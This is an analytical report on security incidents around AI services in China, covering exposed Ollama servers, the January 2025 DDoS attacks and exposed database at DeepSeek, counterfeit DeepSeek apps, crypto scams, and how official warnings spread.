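QiAnXin's 88.9 percent is the most likely source of the State Security ministry's "nearly 90 percent". The two figures match once rounded, and another scan might have produced a different result. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, the addresses at which programs accept requests, and that 98 percent of them had no login gate. However, Mysterium looked at a wider range of software a year and a half later.

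Neither MLex nor the OECD entry confirms that the ministry used QiAnXin's figure. If it did, the claim had become broader by then. The article on the scan gives 88.9 percent as the share of 6,449 active Ollama servers. The editorial at the front of the same magazine gives it as the share of all privately deployed large models. The ministry then applied it to private servers in China, although QiAnXin had not said that the servers it counted were in China.

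The difference is large because a scan cannot count servers behind a working firewall. If there were 100,000 private AI servers and Hunter could reach only 6,449 of them, the 5,730 open ones would make up less than 6 percent of the total. Nobody has published the real number of private servers, so the true share could be well above or below that. QiAnXin measured how rarely owners of reachable Ollama servers had put a login in front of them. Ollama has no login of its own, so one would expect a high percentage of these servers to be open.

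### Signs of outside interference

Strangers were already changing exposed servers before the notices. In January 2025, UpGuard found some servers where the existing models had been replaced with a single entry named "takeCareOfYourServer/ollama_is_being_exposed". UpGuard thought this was probably someone trying to help. In February, QiAnXin reported that people had used automated scripts to find open DeepSeek servers and take over their computing power, causing some to crash. It did not name any victims.

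Rapid7's scan of November 2026 provides the first large count of such traces. Of the 7,675 open servers, 4,209, or 54.8 percent, had entries in their model lists that pointed to outsiders. Cornelißen gives the types, and one server can have several:

- 3,091 servers had markers such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which included the server's own IP address.
- 1,817 had models loaded from a bare IP address.
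- 1,721 had models from free tunnels or throwaway storage sites.
- 1,190 listed names such as gpt-4o or claude-3-opus. These are commercial models that nobody can download, so the entries were probably small models under borrowed names.
- 55 had encoded file paths, for example to the file where Linux keeps its passwords.

Many of these entries look like tests in which a stranger tells the server to fetch a model from an address the stranger controls. If the server connects, the stranger learns that it accepts commands and can connect to outside addresses. Some of the entries dated from June and were still there in November, so the owners had either not looked at their lists or not understood them.

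The file paths are more worrying because they resemble attempts to use CVE-2024-37032, the flaw that Ollama's developers fixed in version 0.1.34. The attackers sought passwords, cloud settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key. Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers were running, and Ransomfeed notes that its read-only check could not show whether any attempt had worked.

The 54.8 percent therefore does not measure successful break-ins. Some markers may come from researchers who were only checking whether a server was open. Owners may use a name like gpt-4o because some software works only if it finds a model with that name. A decoy server could also list such names to attract visitors.

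However, Rapid7's method misses strangers who leave no entry or delete it afterwards. It would have missed most visitors to Lenhard's decoys. About three quarters of the 426,832 requests were only for basic information, such as which models or version the server ran, and about 6 percent of the addresses ever sent a request to generate anything. Visitors who do use the models can be the most costly. The Hacker News reports that Pillar Security traced a criminal service that searched for open model servers, tested the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount.

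Strangers who use an open server may also be able to spend its owner's money. Rapid7 found that 79 percent of the open servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's data centres. If the owner has signed in to an Ollama account on the server, a stranger could use that account through it. Rapid7 found no case of this, and a listed model does not show that anyone had signed in.

SentinelLABS warns of a greater danger, which is that an exposed model could operate other software. More than 48 percent of the hosts in its study advertised "tool calling", which lets a model request actions such as running code or searching files. SentinelLABS concludes that these systems are set up to act, but the evidence doesn't establish this because Ollama reports tool calling as a feature of the model. The tools themselves belong to whatever program the owner has connected to it, and a scan of Ollama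 does not show whether any program is connected.

Cornelißen's account does not break the traces down by country. If the worldwide rate applied in China, strangers would have left traces on about 620 of the 1,130 open servers there, but the real number could be quite different.

### Did the notices reduce exposure in China?

The figures for China are about 52,500 hosts in 2025, 1,712 servers in February 2026 and 1,130 in November. Most of the apparent fall is because the first figure is a total for 293 days, while the others cover much shorter periods.

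LeakIX and Rapid7 are easier to compare, since both counted open servers. Between their scans, the number fell by 34 percent in China, 40 percent in the United States, 37 percent worldwide, and only 4 percent in Germany. If these declines are real, China's was close to the worldwide figure, which does not suggest that the Chinese notices had an effect. The declines may also reflect only the change of scanner. Censys's repeated count rose from 164,088 servers with exposed AI software in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026, though it covers many programs besides Ollama. All of these counts began at least seven months after the notices, too late to show how administrators responded.

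A fair test would need the same company to run the same scan every week from about January to June 2025, removing decoys and recording results by country. Even then, totals alone would not show whether the notices worked. If China had 1,000 open servers on 1 March, and the notices led owners to close 300 while newcomers opened another 500 during the month, the total would still rise to 1,200.

The researchers would therefore have to follow individual servers. They could measure what share of the servers open in China on 1 March had closed by 1 April, then do the same for February. They would need February as a baseline because exposed servers disappear all the time, as suggested by the 36 percent that SentinelLABS saw only once. They would also need to compare China with countries where few administrators read Chinese notices, such as Germany. If the share that closed rose sharply in China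 in March but stayed level in Germany, the notices would be a plausible cause.

Even then, it would be hard to tell which warning had worked, because QiAnXin's magazine, CNVD's record and the Notification Centre's notice all appeared within a week, and weeks of press coverage followed. Servers that change address would make this harder, because each move looks like one closure and one new exposure. Researchers could reduce this error by matching servers by their model lists, which often differ.

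None of the published scans can replace this test. UpGuard counted servers before the notices but gave no total for China, and QiAnXin gave no country figures. SentinelLABS and Censys began scanning around the time of the notices, so their data offers little or no earlier period for comparison. Their weekly records could still show whether Chinese servers closed unusually fast that spring, but the study reports only a single total for the 293 days.

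Chinese organisations are better placed to find out. QiAnXin and the Tsinghua University centre behind the Notification Centre's notice could each compare their records from February and April 2025, if they kept them. The comparison is harder for everyone else because the notice left out the number of exposed servers. The Notification Centre did include a starting figure in its alert on OpenClaw a year later, so outsiders can measure what happened after that alert.

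## The attacks on DeepSeek in January 2025 and who observed them

In late January 2025, about five weeks before CNVD published its record on Ollama, attackers flooded DeepSeek's own website and API with traffic. A DDoS attack can't be observed after it ends, so the public evidence consists of a few lines that DeepSeek posted while its service was failing and reports from Chinese security companies that each saw a different part of the attack.

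### What DeepSeek reported

The incident log on DeepSeek's public status page (DeepSeek, 2025) begins at 21:33 Beijing time on 27 January, when the company started investigating poor performance in its web chat and API. At 00:19 on 28 January it blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and announced in English that it was temporarily limiting registrations. In the milder Chinese half of the message, it told new users that registration might be busy and asked them to try again later. Existing users could still log in.

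The limit applied to people without a Chinese mobile number, according to *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. DeepSeek reported fixes on 28 January, 31 January and 1 February, and closed the incident on 8 February.

The log contains no description of the attacks or measure of their size. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* reports that DeepSeek did not respond to the trade publication's questions. The details all come from other companies.

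### How the attacks changed during January

XLab, QiAnXin's laboratory, gave Global Times an account in three phases. On 3, 4, 6, 7 and 13 January it saw many requests sent to DeepSeek through proxies, machines that forward other people's requests so that the website sees the proxy's address instead of the sender's. XLab called these "suspected" attacks. The caution is justified because people also use proxies to copy data from a website in bulk or to get around regional restrictions, and XLab published no traffic volumes that would distinguish these uses from an attack.

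The attackers relied mainly on reflection on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, and again from 22 to 26 January. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends short questions to thousands of badly configured machines that belong to other people, and forges the return address so that the answers go to the victim. This works best with services whose answers are much longer than the questions. If a 100-byte question draws a 3,000-byte answer, one gigabit of traffic per second becomes thirty. XLab named two such services: NTP, which computers use to set their clocks, and SSDP, which household devices use to find each other.

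Reflected traffic can be enormous, but it is easy to recognise. A chat website has no reason to receive thousands of clock readings it never requested, so its network provider can discard all traffic of that type without inspecting it further. The provider only needs enough capacity to receive the traffic before discarding it.

On 27 and 28 January the main method of attack became a flood of ordinary web requests sent through proxies. These are harder to filter because each one completes a proper connection and asks for a real page, as a customer's browser would. The server has to accept the connection and decrypt the request before it can judge whether the sender is genuine. Blocking the proxies' addresses may shut out customers who use the same ones, and limiting requests per address does little when the attacker uses many addresses. On 29 January XLab was still seeing hundreds to thousands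 of these addresses.

The timing made filtering even harder. Many filters look for departures from a website's usual traffic, but DeepSeek had no normal level of traffic to compare against that week. On 27 January its app overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store and also led the Chinese chart, according to TechNode's *deepseek limits registrations amid large scale cyberattack* (2025). Many new users arriving at once from unfamiliar countries can look much like fake traffic.

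XLab reported that the attacks peaked between 03:00 and 04:00 on 28 January. From 03:00 it also saw many attempts to guess passwords, but it did not report that any succeeded. Password guessing is aimed at getting into accounts rather than shutting down a service, although enough guesses will slow the login system.

### The botnets of 30 January

Early on 30 January, XLab saw two botnets, HailBot and RapperBot, join the attack. They attacked in waves at about 1 am and 2 am, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). Their operators sent orders to the hijacked devices through 118 ports on 16 command servers. XLab said both botnets had long carried out attacks for paying customers, and that each attacked more than 100 targets a day around the world.

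The security company Antiy examined samples of HailBot and RapperBot in its *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek*. Both are based on Mirai, which hijacked cameras and home routers in 2016 and whose source code leaked that September. RapperBot still spreads partly by trying factory-set passwords. HailBot exploits a router flaw catalogued in 2017, and this works only because many owners never update their routers.

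In Antiy's samples, the newer version of RapperBot can send nine kinds of flood, one of them made of web requests. The newer HailBot sample can send eight, none of which imitates a web user. Most of these floods are cruder than the web requests of 28 January, and a provider can often discard them in the same way as reflected traffic. The last stage of the attacks may therefore have been no harder to defend against than the one before it, although XLab told Global Times that DeepSeek's defence had become more difficult at each stage. XLab did not say which kinds of flood the botnets used against DeepSeek.

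XLab also reported that attack commands had risen more than a hundredfold since 28 January. A command tells hijacked devices what to attack, how and for how long. Traffic to DeepSeek did not necessarily rise by the same factor, because the volume depends on how many devices carry out the command, how fast their connections are and how long they keep sending.

The number of commands depends partly on how the operator runs the business. RapperBot's operators limited most customers to attacks of at most 60 seconds, according to the US criminal complaint described by KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site on computer crime. An hour of continuous attack takes at least 60 commands under that limit, but could take only one without it. If an operator sends one order through all 118 ports and an observer counts each copy, a single attack appears as 118 commands.

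XLab gave only the ratio of the increase, without the number of commands. It may have recorded very few commands on 28 January, because the main attack that day used proxies, which do not need commands from a botnet. A rise from five commands to 500, for example, would be a hundredfold increase.

*Botnets never die* (2025), an XLab article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, charts another botnet's attack instructions separately from its capacity of one to three terabits per second. The capacity figure comes from attacks the operators aimed at a testing service to advertise their botnet. XLab gave Global Times no comparable figure for the attacks on DeepSeek.

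### What each company could see

NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek*, published on 31 January 2025, lists three waves of attack on the address of DeepSeek's API, at 15:33 on 25 January, 13:12 on 26 January and 18:09 on 27 January. They lasted 35 minutes on average. Two more waves hit the chat service, late on 20 January and on the morning of 25 January, and lasted more than an hour on average. NSFOCUS named only reflection methods, including one that uses Memcached, a program that websites use to keep data ready in memory.

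XLab and NSFOCUS both reported reflection attacks between 20 and 26 January, but they describe the worst two days differently. XLab reported that proxied web requests became the main form of attack on 27 January. NSFOCUS recorded more reflection attacks that evening and two further waves on the afternoon of 28 January, and did not mention web requests.

Both accounts can be right if the companies' sensors collect different things. Researchers often observe reflection attacks with decoys that pose as badly configured servers. Attackers send these decoys requests with a forged return address, which is the victim's. A decoy can record the target, method and time of an attack, but only for the traffic sent through it, and it receives none of the web requests that travel by other routes. NSFOCUS does not explain how its system works, but its results match what such decoys would produce.

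XLab saw requests passing through proxies, which suggests that it runs some proxies or can observe traffic to them. Its counts of botnet commands probably come from programs that imitate hijacked devices. Such programs cannot measure how much traffic then reaches the target.

In the Chinese-language edition of *Global Times* (Guo and Ma, 2025), a third security company, 360, described much the same sequence as XLab. It added that the web requests began around noon on 27 January, and that DeepSeek moved its service to a new IP address early on 28 January and added another after the botnets joined in. 360 says this comes from its own monitoring, but its account appeared several days after XLab's and follows it closely, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is independent.

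Antiy's study takes the claim that the botnets attacked DeepSeek from XLab and does not confirm it. Antiy then took samples of the two programs from its own library. The samples for which it gives dates first appeared on a public malware-checking service between June 2022 and September 2024, before the attacks began. The samples show what the programs can do, but not what anyone used them for in January 2025.

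None of the companies reported measurements from inside DeepSeek's network. DeepSeek and its network providers were best placed to know how much hostile traffic arrived and how much the filters stopped.

### No official notice

No Chinese state body appears to have published its own notice about these attacks. The accounts in state media come from companies. Guo and Ma interviewed experts from 360 and Antiy and quoted XLab, but cited no finding by CNCERT/CC or the police.

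The February 2025 issue of QiAnXin's magazine also suggests that CNCERT/CC published no notice about the attacks on DeepSeek. Its monthly news digest includes two reports that CNCERT/CC published on 17 January, accusing the United States of hacking a materials research institute and an energy technology company. For the attacks on DeepSeek, the digest cites only DeepSeek's status page and XLab. There could be a notice that neither publication mentions, but a security company would have had little reason to leave it out.

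CNCERT/CC may have seen no need for a notice, because its warnings usually tell readers to change a setting or install an update, and DeepSeek's users could do nothing about a DDoS attack. It may also have helped DeepSeek privately. The state may therefore have been monitoring the attacks even though CNCERT/CC issued no notice.

CNCERT/CC publishes reports on botnets. In 2026, for example, it and QiAnXin jointly released a report on XLab's blog about Dysphoria, a botnet of more than 200,000 devices. No such joint report seems to exist for DeepSeek, so the January attacks are weak evidence that official monitoring had turned towards AI. The visible monitoring was done by the private sector, and XLab already knew both botnets that attacked DeepSeek from their attacks on other targets. The attack methods XLab described would work against any large website.

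### Who was behind the attacks

The Global Times headline of 29 January singled out US addresses, but an IP address identifies only the last machine that handled the traffic. That machine is a third party's badly configured server in a reflection attack, the proxy in a proxied attack, and in a botnet attack it may be a hijacked device such as a camera. NSFOCUS traced 20 percent of the attack sources to the United States, 17 percent to Britain and 9 percent to Australia. Since it recorded only reflection attacks, these shares probably show where badly configured servers are common. XLab listed China among the countries that proxied requests came from.

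XLab said that all of the password-guessing addresses were in the United States and that half of them were VPN exits. A VPN routes a customer's traffic through a server that may be in another country, so the people using those exits could have been anywhere. QiAnXin's magazine later repeated that every address was American but left the VPNs out of its account of the attack.

XLab suggested that the VPN addresses might be connected with DeepSeek's restrictions on overseas users. DeepSeek announced its limit on registrations at 00:19, and the password guessing began less than three hours later. One possible explanation that fits this timing is that the limit made existing accounts more valuable, and people may have guessed passwords to get accounts to use or sell, without meaning to harm DeepSeek.

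XLab also noted that the attack peaked between 14:00 and 15:00 US Eastern time. It inferred that the attackers may have wanted to disrupt DeepSeek's service for overseas users. Attackers in any country could have chosen that hour, so the timing does not show where they were.

NSFOCUS concluded that a professional team had probably planned the attack, partly because it followed DeepSeek to its new IP address. This is weak evidence of skill, because a website has to publish its current address for users to find it, and an attack tool aimed at deepseek.com can look up the new address automatically. By NSFOCUS's times, the next wave came about 13 hours after DeepSeek's announcement.

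HailBot prints the words "hail china mainland" when it runs. Antiy argued that HailBot's author wanted to frame China, since a Chinese speaker would not phrase it that way. In the interview with Guo and Ma, Antiy's chairman, Xiao Xinguang, called HailBot's operators politically hostile to China and said that the attacks certainly had a political background. The 360 expert warned that AI companies might face state-level opponents.

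Antiy's later *Analysis of Three Variants of the HailBot Botnet Attacking DeepSeek* weakens this argument, because it found that many samples print something else. One group has a vulgar joke on the botnet's name, and another prints "I just wanna look after my cats, man." Botnet authors often write jokes and taunts into their programs. Those behind the botnet in XLab's article for APNIC, for example, invited XLab's researchers to dance the conga.

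The phrase about China also predates the attack. A sample containing it had reached the malware-checking service by September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. Even if the author did dislike China, customers choose the targets of a botnet for hire, so the wording in the program is not evidence of which customer chose DeepSeek.

RapperBot's other targets make a campaign against China less likely. In Global Times' *Musk's X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek* (2025), XLab links RapperBot to the attack that disrupted the American social network X on 10 March. XLab recorded attack commands during the hours when X was failing. Elon Musk, who owns X, said the addresses came from "the Ukraine area", a claim with the same weakness as those about US addresses. QiAnXin suggested that large organisations or even states might be supporting RapperBot.

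Five months later, US prosecutors described a much smaller business. In *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Alaska named Ethan Foltz, 22, of Oregon, as the alleged administrator. It said the botnet had roughly 65,000 to 95,000 hijacked devices, mainly video recorders and home routers, and that customers issued the attack commands. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Foltz admitted to investigators that he had built and run the botnet, and said he split the profits with a partner he knew only by an online name.

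In August 2026, Foltz signed an agreement to plead guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026), a local news site. He had not yet entered the plea in court at that point.

The prosecution supports XLab's claim that RapperBot was a hired service. The surviving records show more than 370,000 attacks between April and early August 2025, or roughly 3,000 a day. That is consistent, at least in scale, with XLab's January report that RapperBot's commands reached the thousands on its busiest days.

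However, the case does not reveal who paid for the attack on DeepSeek. Foltz deleted the attack and customer logs about once a week, and the data that investigators recovered begins in April, more than two months after the attack. The prosecutors' announcement does not name DeepSeek. Slashdot's *Oregon Man Accused of Operating One of Most Powerful Attack 'Botnets'*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, lists DeepSeek among the targets but gives no source. The claim may have come from XLab.

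An American apparently ran one of the two botnets, but the customer who ordered the attack may not have been American, and the motive may not have been political. In the months with surviving data, RapperBot had more victims in China than in any other country. KrebsOnSecurity reports that RapperBot's most frequent and lucrative customers were extorting online businesses, including Chinese gambling sites. An attacker might have hoped to extort DeepSeek too, at a time when outages were embarrassing for the company, but this is a guess because none of the published accounts mentions a demand for money.

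### Attack or too many users

DeepSeek's servers might have failed that week without any attack. Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media UK that DeepSeek might have been unable to handle its real users and presented the failure as a cyberattack. Comparing the times of the outages and the attacks is one way to test this.

DeepSeek's log covers the main incident. Pandagle's *Chinese AI Giant DeepSeek Hit by Cyber Attack Impacting Registrations* mentions earlier trouble on 14 and 26 January. IsDown, a service that tracks outages, lists a further outage on 27 January in *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025), its copy of DeepSeek's status updates.

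| Beijing time | Trouble with the service | Attacks that companies reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Website unavailable, restored the same day | None that day; XLab suspected an attack on 13 January |
| 25 January | None mentioned | Reflection attacks on the chat service from 11:18 and the API from 15:33 (NSFOCUS) |
| 26 January | Problems with the R1 API | Reflection attack on the API from 13:12 (NSFOCUS) |
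| 27 January, 10:55 to 14:21 | API outage | Flood of web requests from about noon (360) |
| 27 January, from 21:33 | Web chat and API degraded | Reflection attack on the API from 18:09 (NSFOCUS); flood of web requests (XLab and 360) |
| 30 January, about 01:00 and 02:00 | Incident already open; next update at 23:59 | Two botnets (XLab) |

The outages do not match the reported attacks well. The website failed on 14 January, when XLab reported no attack. NSFOCUS recorded two attacks on 25 January, but Pandagle mentions no trouble that day. The API outage on the morning of 27 January began about an hour before the start time 360 gives for the web flood. DeepSeek did not mention an attack in its updates on that outage, and IsDown notes that users were seeing messages about high traffic.

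The evening incident fits an attack better, because both XLab and 360 reported a flood of web requests that day. Reflection alone is an unlikely cause. If the wave that NSFOCUS recorded at 18:09 lasted the average 35 minutes, it ended almost three hours before DeepSeek began investigating. The peak that XLab recorded came more than five hours into the incident, so it could have prolonged it but not started it.

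Antiy offers the most plausible explanation, that the surge in users and the attacks both contributed. It says the surge had already pushed DeepSeek's servers close to their limit when the attacks arrived. For example, if the servers could answer 10,000 requests a second and users were already sending 9,500, an attacker who added 1,000 would make the service fail. DeepSeek could truthfully blame that attack, even though it would hardly have noticed the same attack a month earlier if users were then sending only 1,000 requests a second.

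Antiy adds that AI services are easier to exhaust than ordinary websites, because generating an answer takes far more computing power than sending a page. In an attack specific to AI, an attacker could keep expensive chips busy with a few carefully designed prompts, without a large botnet. Antiy does not show that anyone attacked DeepSeek this way, and the methods that XLab and NSFOCUS reported do not depend on this technique.

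DeepSeek could settle much of the question by publishing how many requests its servers received each minute, what share its filters blocked, and how many active users were logged in. The number of logged-in users is a useful check because DeepSeek had limited new registrations. If the requests that passed the filters were enough to overload the servers, the surge of users would be the main cause of the overload.

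### The database that needed no attack

While the companies were tracking the floods, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a login. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret API keys. Wiz reported the exposure on 29 January, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a ‘rookie’ cyber error*.

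Wiz found the exposed database within minutes. Its researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses and checked which ports accepted connections. Two unusual ports led to ClickHouse, a program for storing and searching large amounts of data. The researchers could send it commands and list its contents from an ordinary browser. They said an outsider could have taken full control of the database and possibly gone further into DeepSeek's systems. They did no more than list the contents and told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the access.

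The Chinese authorities described this same weakness in Ollama five weeks later. The open database exposed users' conversations even when the chatbot was working normally, whereas a DDoS attack can keep people from using a chatbot but does not by itself reveal what they have written.

Xiao suggested that attackers might use a DDoS attack to distract DeepSeek while they broke into its systems, though he said there was not enough information to judge. Anyone who found the database that Wiz reported would not have needed a distraction. Wiz's evidence is easier to assess than the attack data because Wiz named the addresses and ports, and DeepSeek acted on its report.

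Wiz did not establish how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it first. The oldest log entries dated from 6 January, but DeepSeek could have exposed the database later. QiAnXin's magazine wrote that DeepSeek had prevented a leak by taking the database offline quickly. That is true only if nobody copied the data before Wiz found the database, and checking this would require DeepSeek's access records.

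## Warnings about counterfeit DeepSeek apps and how a warning reaches users

In February 2025 CVERC, the national centre that collects malware, warned of a trojan (a malicious program disguised as a useful one) for Android phones that posed as DeepSeek's app. Anyone who obtains a copy of a malicious app can analyse it, whereas the floods of traffic that hit DeepSeek in January left outsiders almost nothing to examine.

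The real DeepSeek app was about three weeks old. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that it had stayed among the top three free downloads for Apple and Google devices since its debut on 25 January. Many people were looking for the app, and few knew what it should look like. Google's app store does not operate in mainland China, so Android users there get apps from phone makers' stores or directly from websites, where it is easier to distribute a fake.

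### How the fake app took over a phone

In K7 Labs' *Android banking trojan OctoV2 masquerading as Deepseek AI*, researchers at an Indian security company trace one copy to a web page whose address misspelt the name as "deepsekk". The app then took over a phone in four steps:

1. The victim downloads and installs a file called DeepSeek.apk, which puts the genuine DeepSeek icon on the phone.
2. When the victim opens the app, it shows an update screen. Tapping "Update" leads to an Android setting that allows this app to install others.
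3. The "update" turns out to be a second app with the same name and icon.
4. The second app keeps opening the phone's accessibility settings until the victim gives it access.

The update came from inside the first app rather than from the internet. K7 found it packed there as a second app, under a file name that disguised what it was. Antiy's *8 High-risk Instructions* (2025), an analysis by the Chinese security company that also studied the DeepSeek botnets, explains that the first app serves as a disguise for the second, which does the harm, and that this helps the pair get past basic security checks.

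Accessibility access matters most because it lets an app read what is on the screen and press buttons for the user. Android offers it for people who cannot easily see or touch the screen. Antiy found that the trojan used it to record what victims tapped and typed. The trojan could also read and send text messages, copy the contact list, steal Google verification codes and show the attacker the phone's screen. It used its permissions to block victims' attempts to remove it.

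According to Bitcoin Sistemi's *Chinese Government Warns All Cryptocurrency Holders About New Virus via Official Channel*, CVERC classed the program as a new variant of a trojan built for financial theft, and the trojan could also block text messages and steal the list of installed apps. These abilities are more dangerous together. If a victim has a banking app, the attacker can identify the bank from the list of apps and get the password from the recorded typing. When the bank texts a code to confirm a transfer, the trojan can pass it on and hide the message, so the victim may not learn of the transfer until the money has gone.

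Antiy found that the fake app opened DeepSeek's official website, so the victim has a working chatbot the whole time. Unlike the genuine app, the fake one did not require a login, but a new user would hardly notice.

### What the file proves

Antiy found its samples on a shared malware platform that CVERC runs. Members of the public can upload suspicious files there and look up known ones. The platform identifies each file by its hash, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one character of a file changes its hash.

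Antiy published the hash of its main sample on 18 February 2025. K7, which learned of the app from a Twitter post, published the same hash. The two companies therefore examined the same file after finding it by different routes, and they agree about the fake update and the accessibility request. This is firmer evidence than any company published about the botnet attacks.

The file is a type of trojan that was more than three years old when somebody gave it DeepSeek's name and icon. Antiy found that the commands it accepts from the attacker's server are largely the same as those of Coper, a family of trojans known since July 2021. Coper first posed as the app of a Colombian bank, and later as the Chrome browser, Google's app store, McAfee's security software and the delivery company DHL. K7 calls the program OctoV2, and Octo is another name for the Coper family.

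Neither analysis shows how many people installed the trojan. CVERC reported that it was spreading in China, but a sample on the platform shows only that somebody came across the file. Some of its functions, such as stealing Google verification codes, are of limited use against victims in China, which blocks Google's services. The code-stealing function probably dates from the family's earlier campaigns elsewhere, and its presence does not rule out that a criminal aimed this copy at Chinese users.

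CVERC also listed malicious files named DeepSeek.exe and DeepSeek.msi, for Windows, and DeepSeek.dmg, for Apple computers. Windows users could easily recognise a fake because DeepSeek had no Windows program of its own. Securelist's *Trojans disguised as AI*, a report by the security company Kaspersky, describes several groups of websites that claimed to offer one. An Australian company's account on X promoted one of these sites in a post that drew 1.2 million views, though Kaspersky thought bots had made most of the reposts.

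### The police warning about DeepSeekCoin

Other criminals used DeepSeek's name without writing any software. On 2 March 2025, ChainCatcher's *Ministry of Public Security Cybersecurity Bureau* (2025) reported a police warning about a gang that raised money for a "DeepSeek" blockchain project, supposedly built on the company's technology, and then disappeared. Fraudsters also used offers of early access and advanced courses to draw people into fake "official" DeepSeek groups, where they sold a virtual currency called DeepSeekCoin. The buyers lost all the money they put in.

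Some of the schemes were much smaller. BeInCrypto's *China Warns About DeepSeek Crypto Scams Targeting Investors* describes a 39.9-yuan tutorial (about $5.50) whose sellers suggested buyers could earn more than 10,000 yuan a month with DeepSeek. Only four of its 104 pages covered the promised subject. Other sellers charged 299 to 399 yuan for worthless training courses. DeepSeek had said in January that it had issued no cryptocurrency.

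The police did not report the number of victims or the total losses, so the warning does not show how common these frauds were. The frauds had little to do with AI, since the tutorial and the currency would have worked the same way with the name of any company that people associated with quick profits.

The police repeated the warning about fake apps at the same time, and some outlets then conflated it with the warning about the fake currency, DeepSeekCoin. Bitcoin Sistemi called the trojan part of an attack "linked to the scam" and said in its headline that China had warned all cryptocurrency holders about a virus. BeInCrypto wrote that the fraudsters behind the fake currency had also distributed the infected apps. ChainCatcher did not link the two in its report of the police warning. Antiy and K7 do not mention DeepSeekCoin either, and the trojan's methods could be used to steal from any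 financial app.

### From the national platform to a university

ECNS, the English-language site of the state-run China News Service, carried the warning about the trojan on Monday 17 February and reported that it had been announced that day, according to the summary in Ground News' *Trojan virus masquerading as DeepSeek detected in China* (2025).

ECNS credited CNCERT/CC with the announcement, but the web address it gave for the malware platform was CVERC's. The mistake is easy to make because both organisations' English names contain "National Computer" and "Emergency Response". The distinction matters for working out which part of the state is watching AI, because CNCERT/CC answers to the internet regulator, while CVERC has long-standing links with the police.

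Xi'an Jiaotong University, in north-western China, passed the warning to its staff and students on 11 April, 53 days after the ECNS story. Its network centre's alert, *“DeepSeek”仿冒 AI 工具传播木马病毒紧急风险通告* (西安交通大学网络信息中心, 2025), is titled "urgent" and rated high-risk. The centre wrote that the national platform had found the trojan "recently". It did not explain the timing, and may have been responding to a new case on campus or to a request from a higher authority.

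Staff and students could have learned about the trojan before those 53 days were over, from the press in February or the police warning of 2 March. The delay matters more for the warning's details, which can go out of date because criminals often change their websites. By the time Kaspersky published its report, one of the fake DeepSeek sites it was watching had switched to offering a fake program for Grok, xAI's model.

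Two warnings from 2026 suggest that warnings usually pass through the national part of the chain within days. On 18 June China News Service carried a Notification Centre notice about a fake police app, apparently on the day it appeared. The technology news outlet ITHome carried CVERC's round-up of malware for July on 6 August. The state news agency's website, 新华网, carried it three days later in *速查！7月流行计算机病毒当心中招* (2026), via the public security ministry's WeChat account. The delay at one university is too little evidence to conclude that local institutions generally take weeks.

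The university repeated the warning and also advised readers to keep security software running and to deny unknown apps permission to run in the background, use accessibility services or administer the device. It told anyone who suspected an infection to get expert help backing up contacts and restoring the phone, then to watch for unusual logins. The centre also asked readers to upload suspicious files to the national platform, so a student who follows this advice may give CVERC a new sample.

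The centre also made the warning worse by putting it into a form designed for software flaws. The form has headings for the "vulnerability type" and the affected operating systems, which the centre listed as Android, Windows and macOS. The trojan works because a person installs it and grants it permissions, not because of a flaw in those systems or in DeepSeek, so updating the phone does not make a reader safer from it.

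The most serious error is a special reminder that, as of 11 April, DeepSeek offered only a web version and that any installable DeepSeek program was malicious. This was true of Windows programs but false for phones. K7 and Krebs on Security date the official app to January, and in March the police had told people to download the genuine DeepSeek from its website or a mainstream app store. The university's alert itself describes the trojan as an imitation of the "official" app. The centre may have extended a correct statement about desktop computers to phones.

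Readers who believed the reminder would have avoided the trojan, but they might also have deleted a genuine app. Anyone who found DeepSeek in their phone maker's store had reason to doubt the rest of the alert.

The alert was also of limited use to administrators of other networks. It identified the malware only by file names such as DeepSeek.apk, which an attacker can change in seconds and a genuine copy might share. Antiy's hash would have identified the exact file, and K7's web address would have let an administrator block the download page. The alert did not mention banks, although CVERC had classed the trojan as a tool for financial theft. By comparison, the Notification Centre's 2026 notice on the fake police app gave the download address and the name of the real app's developer, and it told victims to freeze their payment accounts and report to the police.

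### DeepSeek as bait

That fake police app had no connection with AI, but it too contained a trojan that stole payment details and gave an attacker control of the phone. The Notification Centre's advice was much the same as CVERC's and the university's: use official sources, check that the app is genuine and be careful with permissions. Most of the 2025 warning would still apply if "DeepSeek" were replaced with the name of a police service, a bank or DHL.

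The same substitution would make the March 2025 notice on Ollama useless, because its advice about a particular port, a missing login and commands that delete or replace models applies only to that software. Attackers who abuse open Ollama servers use the real program, whereas a victim of the fake app may never have used any DeepSeek software except its website.

A single product can also carry both dangers. Kaspersky found malware disguised as Ollama on websites that imitated DeepSeek and, judging by their language, targeted Chinese speakers. When run, it opened a tunnel from the victim's computer to the attacker. An administrator who installed it could follow the Notification Centre's advice to close port 11434 and add a login, and still have an intruder on the machine. That administrator needed a warning about where to download Ollama. QiAnXin's magazine lists a related warning from March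 2025, issued by the industry ministry's vulnerability platform, about phishing attacks aimed at organisations installing DeepSeek on their own machines.

CVERC's discovery of the trojan is weak evidence that China was turning its monitoring towards AI, because the platform identifies malicious files by their contents and behaviour, whatever icon they use. CVERC did not need to know how DeepSeek's model works. The authorities did take an interest in AI as a disguise, however, and BeInCrypto quotes their forecast that trojans posing as AI applications would increase.

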